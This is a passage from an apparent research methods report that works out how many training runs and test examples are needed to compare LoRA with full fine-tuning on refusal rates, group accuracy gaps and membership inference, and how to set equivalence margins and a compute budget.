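runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. This rearranges a formula that Alderete and colleagues use. Suppose the main outcome is the share of harmful requests answered, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per version, and detecting 2 points takes 98. Three runs, the number in two of the refusal studies, could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

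More runs can't make up for a small test set. Suppose accuracy is around 80% and we want to know whether LoRA widens the accuracy gap between two groups by 5 points. Comparing one LoRA model with one baseline model takes about 2,000 people per group in the test set if the models' errors are unrelated, and fewer if both models tend to be wrong about the same people. For membership inference, 1,000 non-members would give only about ten false positives for setting the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, so 10,000 would be safer.

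To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers must also set a margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would consider negligible. In the first encoder test by Alderete and colleagues, the 90% confidence interval for full fine-tuning's lead ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points, so the result was inconclusive under their margin of 2 points. They would have concluded that the methods were equivalent with a margin of 3, or different with a margin of 1.

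Each of the three versions needs 30 runs for the search and 16 for the main test, which makes 138 runs in total. Ding and colleagues report that most of their runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, took less than a day on a single GPU. At that speed, eight GPUs would finish in under three weeks, not counting the shadow models.
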